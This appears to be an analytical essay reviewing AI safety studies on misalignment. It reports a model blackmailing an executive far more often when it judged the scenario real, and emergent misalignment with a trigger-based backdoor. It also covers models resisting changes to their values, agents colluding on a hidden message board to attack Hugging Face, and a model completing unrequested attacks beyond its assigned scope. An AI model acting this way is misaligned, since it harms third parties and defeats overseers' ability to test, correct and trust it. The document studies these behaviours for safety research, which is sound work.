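Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. If models blackmailed people only because they thought the situation was a test or a story, the rate should have been lower when they took it to be real. The model's statements may not reflect what actually determined its behavior, but they make the objection less reassuring.

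The wording of the scenario also had a large effect. As Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) point out in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed the blackmail rate more than removing the conflict between its goal and the company's. This is hard to explain if the blackmail came from a firm commitment to the goal. It is also a reason not to trust a low blackmail rate in a test, since users won't all word their instructions the way the test designers did.

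Explicit moral rules don't guarantee good conduct either. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent may have to let people die or harm someone to save them. The agent earns points for reaching a destination, and its designers rank the moral norms it should follow. In one example, the higher of two norms has a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1, so a one-percentage-point improvement on the higher norm counts twice as much as perfect obedience to the lower. Standard methods for training agents under safety constraints still had important limitations. These agents were simple game players, so the results are evidence about training methods rather than about how language models behave.

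### Narrow training and broad misconduct

A small amount of training can change how a model behaves in areas the training didn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. On eight selected questions that had nothing to do with code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers.

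In another version of the training, users asked for the same flawed code for a class on computer security. The broad misconduct disappeared, so insecure code alone didn't cause it. In the original version, the model had apparently generalized from examples of an assistant hiding flaws that would harm the user, and learned to behave more like someone who doesn't mind harming people.

A little further training can move a model away from decent values, so Heylighen's point that models learn values from human writing is less comforting.

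The effect doesn't require a highly capable model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in a model with half a billion parameters by training on bad advice. The effect also seems reversible. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI reported that training on a few hundred examples of good behavior could restore a misaligned model. But someone has to notice the problem first, and ordinary tests would miss it in a model like one Betley's team trained, which misbehaved only when a prompt contained a certain trigger.

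Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the misconduct is broad but uneven, with a model answering some questions much worse than others. They tried several training schedules but found no convincing case in which the model learned the narrow task equally well without the wider damage. However, they could use the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. Developers might therefore be able to predict where a model is vulnerable, at least for a kind of training they already suspect is harmful.

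### Coherent goals or a hot mess

The classic argument about superintelligence imagines a system that pursues one wrong goal consistently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models are becoming more like that. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. If a model's preferences are coherent, assigning each outcome a utility should be enough to predict its choices. The team let each utility vary around an average:

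P(model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. For example, if *x* has an average utility one unit higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1 percent. When these models answered open-ended questions, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

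Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models had more coherent preferences. They were also less willing to have their values changed in the future, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would predict, but they generally had a weaker preference for outcomes that gave them coercive power.

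These answers concern imaginary outcomes, and the method may make them look more coherent than they are. The team asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. If a model calls theft worse than lying 90 percent of the time when theft comes first, but only 20 percent of the time when lying does, the average is 55 percent. That looks like a mild view about theft, but the model is mostly choosing whichever comes first.

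Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that averages can hide much of this instability. They asked five models which of two acts was worse, using seven kinds of wrongdoing at six levels of severity, with the options in both orders. This gave 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking, whereas tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking in only about one set in 416 (7!/2²¹). But the model followed its ranking at least 90 percent of the time on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

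Reversing the order of the options changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same ranking, with physical harm at the top. The models answered without reasoning first, and might be more consistent if they reasoned before answering. Averaging can't explain all of Mazeika's result, because his team pooled the small models' answers in the same way and found less coherence.

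Agents' behavior is also unstable. Libert and colleagues put nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak, but its instructions are to wait for approval before intervening. The researchers reworded each case in five ways without changing any morally relevant fact, and ran 10,500 trials per model. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model was coherent in all three jobs, and doing well in one didn't predict doing well in another. The researchers chose dilemmas with two defensible answers, so small influences could easily tip the decision. Models may be steadier when one option is plainly wrong.

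Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether more capable models fail more or less consistently. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's errors can come from bias, like those of a clock that is always ten minutes slow, or from variance, like those of a clock that is fast one day and slow the next. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have a large bias. The researchers defined incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance, and estimated it by giving models the same task at least 30 times.

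Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

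This is good evidence that greater intelligence doesn't always make a system more single-minded. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model's total error is 10 units, 8 from bias and 2 from variance, and a larger model's is 2 units, 1 from each. Incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent, even though the larger model has half as much variance.

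The tasks also had fairly clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could dominate as models improve, because a capable model will reliably do what earned the reward. This case matters most for premise 3. An incoherent system isn't necessarily safe either, because one that does something terrible in one run out of fifty could still do it many times a day.

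### Attacks that nobody requested

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

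If METR is right, the agents were pursuing something connected to their assignment, not money or revenge, and they went ahead despite Hugging Face's right to be left alone. This resembles the conflicts Bostrom expected instrumental convergence to cause. It also fits goal misgeneralization, since an agent trained to score well may aim to satisfy the scorer rather than exercise the skill it measures. But METR had to infer the motive from what the agents did and wrote, and such evidence can mislead.

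The attack doesn't clearly support either side of the debate about coherence. Hundreds of agents cooperated over several days, which is hard to dismiss as random error, but about 500 of the agents in the test didn't join.

The UK AI Security Institute found similar conduct in a fully simulated environment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

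OpenAI later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope. This is evidence that a newer model can still lack restraint. It also shows that a developer can find such a problem and act before release, as people who expect gradual progress hope. But withholding a release can't prevent harm during testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack took place.

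Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated AI researchers had mitigated ten failures chosen as targets, which is evidence that AI can also help fix these problems. It is weaker evidence that AI can help with failures nobody has identified. If such methods work widely, more capable AI could speed up safety research as well as misconduct.

### What a difference between two models can show

The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 percent looks like a jump in bad conduct. But an unrequested attack requires both an attempt and the skill to finish it:

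P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models attempted the attack in 30 percent of runs. The rise would then mean that the success rate per attempt went from 21 to 97 percent, with no change in how willing the models were. If both instead succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, the share of runs in which they tried would have risen from about 10 to 49 percent. The published rates alone don't show whether the rise reflects greater skill, as in the first case, or worse morals, as in the second.

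Even if the models differed only in skill, that skill may not have improved abruptly. If an attack has ten steps and both models always try it, an increase in accuracy from about 76 to about 88 percent per step raises the success rate from 6.3 to 29.2 percent. Two models also don't establish a trend, so we can't tell from this comparison how many years ahead of trend GPT-6 Astra was.

The two models differ in training as well as ability, and a change in how OpenAI rewarded them could have altered their conduct even if their general intelligence had stayed the same. The institute also switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards, so the figure for that model applies to the underlying model rather than the product people could buy. Users of a later release with stronger safeguards might see fewer attacks even if the underlying model were more inclined to make them.

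An apparent improvement can also be misleading if newer models are better at recognizing tests. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55 percent of runs when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent when it stated that the situation was a test. If a model with those tendencies recognized 20 percent of runs as tests, it would blackmail people in about 45 percent of runs overall. If its successor had the same tendencies but recognized 90 percent, the rate would fall to about 11 percent. Developers might credit their safety training with the drop when only the model's ability to recognize tests had changed.

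A better comparison would keep the instructions, tools and safeguards the same for both models, and count attempts separately from successes. It would also use several wordings, given how much wording affected the agents in Libert's study. To find out whether conduct changed abruptly, developers could run the same test on snapshots saved throughout a model's training. A sharp rise in attempts between two neighboring snapshots would be much stronger evidence of a jump than a difference between two finished products. The rise might still reflect a change in the training data at that point, so developers would need to repeat the training run without that change.
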